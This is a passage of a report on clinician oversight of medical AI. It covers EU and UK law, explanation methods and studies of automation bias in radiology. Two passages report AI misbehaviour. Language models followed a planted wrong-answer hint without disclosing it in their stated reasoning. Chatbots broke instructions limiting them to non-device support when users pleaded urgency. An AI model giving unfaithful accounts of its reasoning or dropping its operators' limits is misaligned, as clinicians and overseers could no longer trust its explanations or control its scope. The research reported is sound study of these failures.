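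Article 14 ends with a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Lawmakers set no such rule for medicine. Where two people must read a mammogram, the screening programme requires it.

### What the hospital has to do

Article 26 sets the duties of the deployer, such as a hospital. The hospital must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.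 It must report serious incidents immediately and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

These duties address real working conditions more closely than the US criteria do, under which the developer only states that it expects users to have enough time. A hospital that gives the job to a junior doctor who can't overrule the system would be in breach. But Article 26 doesn't mention time. "Support" could arguably include it, yet the Act doesn't limit how many outputs one person may review in an hour, and it leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff.

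The Act requires that people be told when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, and it gives them a right to an explanation of those decisions. Both provisions apply only to uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include the triage of emergency patients. Most medical AI is high-risk through the first annex, which lists product laws, so neither provision covers a woman whose mammogram the software has read.

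### How would anyone show that oversight works?

The AI Act requires effective oversight but does not define a measure of effectiveness. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use and test the systems against metrics chosen in advance, but neither duty covers the accuracy of the clinician and the system together. A provider can document a warning about automation bias, an override button and a training module without knowing what share of the system's false marks radiologists reject.

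Device law helps a little, because the MDR requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use, taking account of users' training and working environment. Companies usually run usability tests to do this. A notified body could ask a company to include some wrong AI outputs in such a test, but neither law requires the body to ask.

Technical standards may fill the gap. A provider is presumed to comply with the Act if it follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies will therefore produce whatever the standard on oversight requires, whether that is a count of errors caught or a description of the interface. According to Taylor Wessing, EU lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems partly because the standards were not finished.

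If a system's logs record what the clinician did with each output, the hospital can compare those choices with later diagnoses to find out whether overrides helped or hurt. The Act requires the hospital to keep its logs but not to make this comparison.

### A later start, and perhaps a smaller reach

Under the original AI Act, the high-risk duties for medical devices were to start on 2 August 2027. On 7 May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a political agreement, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, to move that date to 2 August 2028. The new date takes legal effect only once both institutions formally adopt the agreement and the EU publishes it in its Official Journal. The law firm Taylor Wessing expected this to happen before 2 August 2026.

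The final agreement also keeps medical devices under the Act's high-risk duties for now. Industry associations including MedTech Europe had asked that companies be allowed to meet the AI requirements through device law alone, and the Parliament had proposed a change to that effect. The agreement lets the Commission limit particular requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones. It also narrows the term "safety component", so that AI used only for convenience or efficiency inside a device is no longer high-risk unless its failure would endanger someone.

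Even in 2028, the duties won't apply to every product. The Act generally exempts systems already on the market before the start date unless their design later changes significantly, though it has separate provisions for systems meant for public authorities. A hospital could therefore be using two mammogram tools, with Article 14 applying only to the newer one.

In December 2025 the Commission also proposed revising the MDR and the parallel regulation on laboratory tests. According to the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025), the proposal aims to streamline particularly burdensome and disproportionate requirements, especially for low- and medium-risk devices. The changes should save €3.3 billion a year, including €2.4 billion in administrative costs.

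The proposal would rewrite Rule 11 so that some software falls into a lower class. Software that drops to class I would generally no longer need assessment by a notified body. Without that assessment, it would also cease to be high-risk under the AI Act, which could remove the duties towards the person who oversees it.

In the other change, the Commission wants to move medical devices from Section A of the AI Act's first annex to Section B, which includes aircraft and cars. The high-risk duties now apply to medical devices directly because they are in Section A. For products in Section B, the Commission must take the Act's requirements on the system, including Article 14, into account when it writes detailed rules under the sector's own law. This does not extend to the deployer duties in Article 26, so hospitals would lose those duties unless lawmakers put them somewhere else, and device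 law is mainly concerned with manufacturers.

MedTech Europe and its allies argue that companies would otherwise have to comply with two sets of largely overlapping rules. They have a good case on risk management, technical documentation and monitoring after sale, all of which the MDR already requires. A small company that has to prove the same point twice, perhaps to assessors who interpret it differently, may delay a useful product or never launch it in Europe. The argument is weaker on oversight, because although the MDR has rules on errors in use, it has no equivalent of the five abilities in Article 14 and does not require hospitals to give their overseers training and authority.

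Health Action International, a non-profit group that works on access to medicines and patient safety, objects that patients would lose safeguards under the revision. On 3 December 2026, when the Parliament's public health committee voted on the revision, TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing bodies, also warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent tests could create new risks for patients. The association has a commercial interest in the outcome because notified bodies earn fees from the assessments that the proposal would cut. MedTech Europe has a commercial interest on the other side.

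The committee largely kept the Commission's proposal but made some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text before the law changes. If they agree before August 2028 and accept the move to Section B, Article 14 may never apply directly to a medical device.

### When a score is already a decision

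EU data protection law affects the clinician's role indirectly, through patients' rights. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, laws that authorise the decision and explicit consent. When the decision uses health data, the only exceptions are explicit consent and a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both require suitable safeguards.

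In December 2023, the Court of Justice made it less safe for a hospital to assume that Article 22 doesn't apply as long as a clinician signs off each case. The ruling concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the agency. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it merely supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

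The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender would owe one but wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

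The ruling was about credit, and how far it extends to hospitals is unsettled. Its reasoning fits hospitals where nurses send patients home whenever a triage score is low and seldom look further, because the software has arguably made the decision before any nurse sees the patient. Such a hospital would need the patient's explicit consent or a suitable law permitting automated decisions of this kind. European data protection authorities had already advised in 2018 that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

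Clinicians can agree with the software often without drawing strongly on it. A radiologist who reads every image before seeing the AI's result, and then finds that it matches her own in 98 cases out of 100, has relied on it very little. Another radiologist with the same rate of agreement may have accepted every result the AI gave. To tell them apart, a court would need evidence of what each would have decided without the AI.

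### The UK's proposals

Similarly, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. British device law is older and looser than the EU's, because Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002, which are based on the directives that the MDR replaced and contain no Rule 11. Many companies therefore declare their own AI software to be class I, and the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare has concluded that some of it may need more oversight before use, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

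The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) does not regulate software as a medical device if it is intended solely to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes "for a clinician to review". HTN reports that the agency advises users to consider carefully what they need for safe deployment. Safety therefore depends heavily on the clinician who reviews the software's output.

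The MHRA set up the Commission in September 2025 as an independent advisory body. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports that the Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026 after hearing from more than 12,000 people. They broadly supported medical AI, on conditions that included meaningful human oversight. The Commission's research partner, the Health Foundation, also held workshops with 78 members of the public, who made accuracy their top priority and regarded human oversight as a critical condition.

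Of the Commission's recommendations, staged authorisation would change the most for clinicians. The Commission compares it to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight restrictions, and the MHRA would grant fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe in practice. HTN reports that the first users could be healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. The supervised period would be a good time to measure how often clinicians catch the model's errors, because hospitals would already be monitoring it closely and collecting evidence.

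The Commission wants the MHRA to issue guidance for manufacturers on human factors (the study of how people work with equipment and in organisations). HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England's health service, welcomes the idea in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) and describes the guidance as covering the development, design and testing of AI devices. Testing could produce evidence about clinician review, provided that the MHRA asks manufacturers to try out their products with clinicians and not only on stored data.

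Trials in the MHRA's own AI Airlock scheme, where companies and regulators try out new devices together, had cast doubt on clinician review as a permanent safeguard. The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* found that adequate oversight may look different over a device's lifecycle and that treating it as a "fixed" safety control may be inadequate. A doctor who checks every line of the first hundred AI-written letters may skim the next thousand, and a software update may introduce errors that nobody has learned to look for.

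ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, goes further. It warns that a human in the loop can become a superficial form of governance, in which someone remains nominally responsible for a decision that the system has in practice already settled. It suggests protecting human judgment through evidence requirements and limits on what AI may do.

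The Commission proposes spreading oversight beyond the individual clinician through continuous monitoring of devices in use, tools to help hospitals judge whether they are ready for a product, and contracts that state which risk controls the manufacturer and the hospital will each provide. It also recognises that clinicians could be blamed for risks they can't manage. Monitoring could reveal a fall in the software's accuracy that no single doctor would notice, but it wouldn't help a doctor recognise an individual wrong result.

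The UK has also accepted, in the MHRA's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, that manufacturers should state how far users can interpret and question the basis of an output. Such a statement comes closest to the American idea of independent review, but in the UK it informs the user and doesn't exempt the product from regulation.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026 and set out first steps for each. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to introduce and monitor AI safely at the scale now needed.

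## Can a clinician review the basis of an AI recommendation?

The US exemption for decision support depends on whether a clinician can review the "basis" of a recommendation. That basis might be the patient facts the software used, the steps it took to turn them into an answer, or the evidence that its answers are usually right. A doctor can check all three for a simple rule, but nobody can follow the steps of a neural network or language model during a clinic, and usually the developer can't follow them either.

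A clinician can sometimes check an AI recommendation without following the steps that produced it, as when a radiologist looks for herself at a spot that software has marked on a mammogram.

### Four kinds of software

Software that applies a guideline, such as the kidney-failure tool in the FDA's examples, is the easiest to check. The doctor can compare a test result with the guideline's limit in a minute or two. Checking whether the limit itself is right would take much longer, but doctors face that problem with paper guidelines too.

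A points-based risk score is almost as easy to check. One widely used score estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure, and two each for an earlier stroke and for being 75 or older. A doctor can add up the points by hand and notice if the software has counted a diagnosis the patient never had. But the doctor can't tell from the total why an earlier stroke counts double, or whether the patients whose data produced the score resemble the one being treated.

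*Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) calls models of this sort interpretable, because the user sees the same function that produces the answer. Such models can be as accurate as opaque ones. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) cites a stroke model that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods and was as easy to read as a conventional score.

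A neural network that reads images calculates its result from the brightness of each pixel, using millions of learned weights. The radiologist can confirm that the image belongs to the right patient and is sharp enough, and can look for the abnormality herself, but she can't find out how the network combined the pixels. Some networks also estimate a woman's risk of developing breast cancer over the next five years from a mammogram that looks normal to radiologists. The radiologist can't check that estimate or how the network reached it.

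A language model can write out reasons for its recommendation, and a doctor can check each stated fact against the patient's record and each medical claim against what she knows or can look up. But she can't tell from the text whether those reasons produced the recommendation, or which facts in the record had no effect on it.

### How heatmaps and feature lists are made

Developers try to make opaque models reviewable by adding a post hoc explanation, generated by a second program after the model answers. For images this is usually a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which colours the areas that influenced the output most. A common method, Grad-CAM, uses one of the network's last layers, where the image has become a coarse grid of detected patterns. For a chest X-ray, for example, it calculates how much the pneumonia score would rise if each pattern were slightly stronger. It then adds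 the patterns together, weighted by those amounts, and stretches the resulting grid over the X-ray.

For data from a patient's record, the explanation is more often a ranked list of features. A method called LIME makes many slight changes to the inputs and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. Another method, SHAP, takes the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction and assigns each feature a share of it. In an invented example, the average predicted risk of sepsis is 10% and the software gives one patient 34%. With only the patient's age, it would give 14%. With only the level of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness, it would give 26%. Age adds 4 percentage points if it is included first and 8 if it is included after lactate, so SHAP assigns it the average, 6. Lactate adds 16 or 20, so it gets 18. The two shares add up to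 the 24-point difference.

The arithmetic is exact, but it describes the model's behaviour, and the model may be wrong. If the software has learned to give too much weight to lactate, SHAP will correctly show that lactate raised the score. Most methods also only approximate the model. Babic and colleagues point out that the explaining program learns from the opaque model's predictions, not from the original medical data, while the opaque function "remains the basis" for the decisions. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin making a similar point, that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so the original would be unnecessary.

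Another weakness of heatmaps is that they show where the network is responding but not what it has recognised there. Cinà and colleagues note that when a map highlights a kidney, the doctor can't know whether the network has also recognised a kidney or is responding to something else in the same place. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained networks. A map that traces the outline of the heart and lungs looks sensible whether or not the network has learned anything about them. Changing a few pixels may also produce a quite different explanation.

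Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes how, in 2022, Rajpurkar and colleagues compared seven heatmap methods with human experts at locating signs of ten conditions on X-rays, including lung lesions and an enlarged heart. In Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*, Rajpurkar concluded that the maps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". When a map misses the lesion, a radiologist can't tell from that one map whether the method described the network badly or the network used some other part of the image.

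### Can an explanation justify a single decision?

Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who works on machine learning in health, and her colleagues argue that explanations don't let a clinician review the basis of a recommendation for an individual patient. According to Cinà and colleagues' account of the argument, explanations can be useful for studying how a model behaves in general. But for one patient, the user has to judge whether the explanation is sensible, often can't, and relies on unsupported intuition instead. If a heatmap highlights the part of the lung where the doctor already suspects pneumonia, she is likely to feel reassured, though the map would probably look much the same if the network had mistaken a harmless shadow for pneumonia.

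Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", meaning users believe they understand the model better when they don't. People tend to build a story around whatever reasons they receive, and a simple reason can make them overconfident. If explanations were required, developers might also have to give up accurate models that no simple function can approximate. Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions about fairness. If software helps decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model from the start, even a less accurate one, so that everyone can see the rules in advance.

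Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to images, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor, while a body mass index or a blood glucose result does. If the list shows that the software treated a laboratory result as harmless and the doctor finds it worrying, she has a specific reason to distrust the prediction. Doctors who report such cases can also expose a fault that affects many patients, and developers can use explanations to discard an implausible model before any trial. Ghassemi accepts part of this. In a 2020 talk, summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, she recommended using explanations to audit systems for flaws and biases, and telling doctors when a model is likely to be wrong.

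Hatherley and colleagues add that human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgment, and other doctors rely on those reasons anyway. That is true, but a doctor can question a colleague and has usually seen how the colleague's earlier decisions turned out. Hatherley and colleagues also cite stronger evidence, an experiment in which radiologists using heatmaps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than radiologists who saw the AI's output alone. The heatmap group more often followed correct predictions and overruled wrong ones.

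The strongest argument for explanations is that they expose gross errors. If the heatmap for a pneumonia diagnosis highlights a metal marker in the corner of the X-ray, a doctor should be able to reject the diagnosis without understanding neural networks.

### Do clinicians notice when the explanation is absurd?

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested almost exactly this between April 2022 and January 2023. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions and viewed chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Each clinician was asked to judge two cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three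 with a deliberately biased one. About half also saw a heatmap with each AI prediction.

One of the biased models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for every patient aged 80 or older. Malcom and Smith write in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the University of Michigan's account of the study, that the model's heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. A clinician who understood the heatmaps had good reason to discard the prediction.

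| | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations recovered about two of those points. That improvement was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. A useful benefit is therefore still possible, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two thirds of the participants hadn't known that AI could be biased by patients' demographics, so training might help more than a better visual explanation. Jabbour said the difficulty is that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

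Explanations can also speed up agreement. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), also earlier evidence, describes a study by Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues that compared two kinds of explanation. They asked 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to read eight chest X-rays each. The physicians looked at each X-ray before seeing advice from a simulated AI, which was correct in three quarters of cases. Some of the advice came with a "local" explanation, a box around the suspicious area, and the rest came with a "global" one, a set of similar images from earlier patients.

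When the advice was correct, physicians reached the right diagnosis in 92.8% of cases with boxes and 85.3% with similar images. When it was wrong, they did so in only 23.6% of cases with boxes and 26.1% with similar images, and the researchers found no evidence of a real difference between the two. Physicians also accepted or rejected advice faster when it came with a box, even when the box was in the wrong place or supported the wrong diagnosis. The study didn't compare either kind of explanation with unexplained advice, so it can't show whether either is better than none. But it gives little support to the idea that physicians check advice more closely when the explanation is more specific.

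The most encouraging result comes from a mammography study from Milan, *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026). Six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: first unaided, then with AI, then with AI and Grad-CAM heatmaps. Without telling them, the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale like the one radiologists use to grade suspicion of cancer. A one-category shift can be the difference between a follow-up scan and a biopsy.

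AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* gives the results for the altered cases. Half the time, radiologists saw the AI's recommendation before deciding. They followed its wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. The other half of the time, radiologists decided before seeing the recommendation. They then changed a correct reading to match the AI in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%) without heatmaps and 31 of 180 (17.2%) with them. The least experienced radiologists benefited most from heatmaps, and their rate of following wrong advice fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. On the unaltered cases, accuracy was 86.2% unaided and 90.1% with AI and heatmaps.

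Halving the error rate is a large effect and contradicts Jabbour's result, but there are reasons to be cautious about it. The study had only six readers, all from one centre, and half the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists always saw the heatmaps in the third session, after they had read every case twice and used the AI once. The errors were also artificial. If the researchers altered the recommendation but kept the network's original heatmap, the two would sometimes disagree, and a radiologist could notice the mismatch. When a network makes its own mistake, the heatmap comes from the same mistaken calculation and may well agree with the wrong recommendation. In Jabbour's experiment, the researchers built the fault into the model itself, which is closer to what a hospital would face.

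*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how explanations can improve results without helping people recognise errors. Adding written explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice didn't differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. If an AI is right more often than it is wrong, anything that makes people follow it more will raise their average score. Overall accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether people are checking the advice better. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) finds the same pattern in earlier clinical research, where almost every type of explanation changed how much weight clinicians gave to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.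 It also reports that experienced physicians resisted incorrect advice better than lay people did.

### Explanations in a language model's own words

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested written AI explanations on 101 US radiologists. Each read a short description and at least one scan for 20 published cases, then typed a diagnosis in their own words. A control group had no AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

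| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first item) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify the model's errors. It clearly did compared with the list, but not compared with a bare diagnosis, since radiologists shown the reasoning and those shown only a diagnosis followed wrong advice about equally often. The reasoning group did better than the bare-diagnosis group because they followed correct advice more often and because the model was right more often in their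 group. Some of this advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for the model's accuracy, but it disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three.

The number of wrong diagnoses was also small. GPT-4 was wrong on five, seven and four of the 20 cases in the three formats, and not always on the same ones. Still, the result for lists is some evidence against the FDA's 2022 preference for several options over a single answer. Radiologists in this experiment followed a wrong first item on a list more than twice as often as a wrong answer given alone. The researchers suggest that a list of five options may look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of others. GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists, so on these cases the radiologists would have done better to accept everything it proposed.

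Even a helpful explanation may not give the model's real reason. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. They blanked out the elements of each model's stated reasoning one at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. But an answer can stay the same even if the model did rely on the removed element, just as a good doctor who sees three signs of heart failure would keep the diagnosis after losing one of them.

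In another test, which is harder to dismiss, they added a hint naming a wrong option as correct, and the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. In a hospital, a mistaken diagnosis from an earlier visit could have the same effect. The doctor could then read a fluent argument based on symptoms and test results, with no sign that the model had taken its answer from the earlier diagnosis.

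A correct answer also doesn't guarantee that a model's stated reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) used 150 exam questions and found that the stated reasoning often influenced correct answers less than wrong ones. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes faithfulness as the clearest gap in how researchers test these models, and warns that tests of completeness or correctness can't replace tests of faithfulness.

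### Judging a tool by its record

Doctors already depend on laboratory tests they couldn't explain. Few could describe how an analyser measures potassium, but they act on the result because the laboratory regularly checks the machine against samples with known values. They also know how the test tends to fail. If a patient who seems well has a dangerously high potassium result, the doctor suspects that blood cells burst in the tube and orders another sample.

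Babic and colleagues would treat medical AI like drugs that physicians prescribe without knowing the details of the trials. They want regulators to focus less on whether a system's outputs can be explained and more on how the system performs when its intended users work with it, with well-designed clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. Philosophers call the underlying idea reliabilism, and Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* discusses it as one of the main alternatives to explanation. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) turns the idea into questions for clinicians to ask, such as whether researchers studied patients like theirs, what the tool was compared with, and what happens when the tool is wrong.

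Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations can't replace trials, but they doubt the comparison with drugs. Hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines, because someone has to understand how the machine can fail. Trials also go out of date and often leave out the kinds of patients doctors see. A doctor who knows a tool's error rate still can't tell which of its answers are wrong. She can repeat a potassium test, but running the same software on the same image will usually give the same answer. She needs a source of information that doesn't share the software's faults, such as her own reading of the image or a different test.

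Reviewing a tool's track record instead of its reasoning would change what the US criterion means. The fourth criterion exempts only software that lets professionals avoid relying primarily on its recommendations, and a doctor who acts on a potassium result because the test is reliable is relying primarily on the result. If validation results alone counted as the basis, an opaque model could avoid regulation because of studies that no regulator had examined. Each doctor would then have to judge those studies, a job that regulators and laboratories do for blood tests. Trust based on a proven record is therefore a reason to test opaque tools properly as devices rather than exempt them.

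### Chatbots, device functions and citations

General-purpose language models make the boundary even less clear, because the same product can summarise a guideline in one reply and direct emergency treatment in the next. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, tested whether instructions could keep two models within the exemption. They told GPT-4 and Llama-3 that they were unauthorised decision-support tools and must not give specific diagnoses or treatment directives, especially in time-critical situations. For each of five specialties, they then asked about preventive care and about an emergency, such as sepsis, stroke or cardiac arrest, and repeated every request five times.

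Both models kept to the rules in their final replies on preventive care. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's replies and 52% of Llama-3's gave device-like support, such as recommending intravenous antibiotics for sepsis. When the user pleaded that they were "just an intern" and didn't know what to do, the rates were 80% for GPT-4 and 36% for Llama-3. The advice was clinically appropriate throughout, including the emergency advice that broke the rules. Both models are now old, but the FDA's limit on urgent decisions remains.

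Such replies don't automatically make a chatbot a medical device, because US law bases that status on the developer's intent. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that language models intended to influence clinical decisions come under device rules, while general-purpose models carry disclaimers against that use. The disclaimer doesn't change the text a doctor gets when asking about a patient in septic shock.

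Many of these products now cite their sources, which makes them look more like the guideline tools that the FDA exempts. A citation lets a clinician check some things. If a model recommends an antibiotic dose and links to a guideline, the doctor can confirm that the guideline exists, is current and gives that dose. She may also find that the guideline halves the dose in kidney disease, which the model's answer omitted. Once she has read the guideline and applied it to her patient, she has her own basis for the decision and doesn't need to know how the model reached its answer.

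A doctor can't tell from the citation whether the model based its answer on that source or found the source afterwards to support an answer it already had. The citation also doesn't reveal a newer guideline that the model missed, or an allergy in the patient's record that makes the drug dangerous. To find those, the doctor has to search the literature and read the record herself, which is the work she hoped to avoid by using the model.

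## Do radiologists and dermatologists catch the AI's mistakes?

Radiologists and dermatologists can look at the image themselves, but they may not notice when the software is wrong. In July 2026, the journal *Radiology* published an eye-tracking study that tested this with mammograms.

### Cancers the AI didn't mark

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of ten people who read mammograms for the NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They first read 60 mammograms without AI while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial tool, which marked every area it scored at 10 or more on a scale of suspicion from 0 to 100. The researchers had deliberately included many cases on which the tool failed. The tool missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked harmless tissue in 14 of the 20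 women without cancer.

On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% (ten cancers) without AI and 39% (five or six) with it.

The tool's false marks did not have this harmful effect. Among the 14 healthy women with false marks, median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, so readers recalled fewer of them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three false marks, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read alone, but only two did when they saw the marks. The low scores may be the reason, since a reader who is already worried about an area may find a score of 35 reassuring even though the software has marked it.

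Because the round with AI always came second, both changes could also have come from readers being less willing to recall anyone in that round. The eye-tracking data are some evidence against this, because the readers' gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. On cancers that the AI missed, they made 0.44 fixations (steady looks at one spot) per second, compared with 0.47 without it. On cases with false marks, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56.

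According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib and colleagues think that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area, and so missed cancers. But over a reading of 25 seconds, the difference is less than one fixation. That seems too little to explain why readers missed about four of the ten cancers they had found before, unless the change was larger at the cancer itself than on average. Some readers may well have looked straight at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI hadn't marked it.

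Another eye-tracking study found that the same influence can help radiologists. In RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI, they were more accurate overall and spent more time looking at areas with lesions. They also looked at less of the breast, according to *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*. Marks seem to draw a reader's eyes, which helps when the mark is on the cancer but leaves less attention for the unmarked tissue, where any cancer the AI missed would be.

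### The joint miss rate

These figures can go into the formula for joint misses, in which the AI's miss rate is multiplied by the clinician's miss rate on the cases that the AI missed. Suppose a tool misses 10 of every 100 cancers. Readers in the study missed 29% of such cancers alone and 61% with the AI's output on the screen:

Reading alone: 10% × 29% = 2.9%

Reading with AI: 10% × 61% = 6.1%

Of the ten cancers that the AI misses, the readers would catch about seven if they never saw its output and about four if they did. The 2.9% already accounts for cancers that are hard for software tending to be hard for people too, because the readers' 29% miss rate comes from cancers that the software had missed. Showing readers the AI's output causes them to miss the other 3.2 cancers per 100.

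This illustrative calculation can't predict what would happen in a screening programme, because it combines an invented miss rate with medians from ten readers and 14 cancers, all of which one company's tool had missed. A different tool would miss different cancers, perhaps ones easier for a radiologist to see. Hall reports that the readers also had little experience using AI, so they may not have known how often it fails.

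The sum also leaves out the 90 cancers that the AI marks, some of which a reader working alone would miss. If the marks helped readers find an extra 3.6% of those 90, the gain would offset the 3.2 cancers lost. Readers can therefore be a weak check on the AI's misses and still find more cancers with AI than without it, but only trials in real screening programmes can show whether this happens.

AuntMinnie reports that Taib and colleagues want companies to set their tools to miss fewer cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks. They also don't want the tools to make more marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. These aims conflict unless the software improves, because the simplest way to make an existing tool miss fewer cancers is to have it make more marks.

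### Earlier experiments

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI had suggested a grade for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

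| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, and still chose the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But the table compares different mammograms, not the same ones with and without AI. If the 12 with wrong suggestions were harder to grade, that would explain part of the gap. A wrong grade also doesn't always change what happens to the patient.

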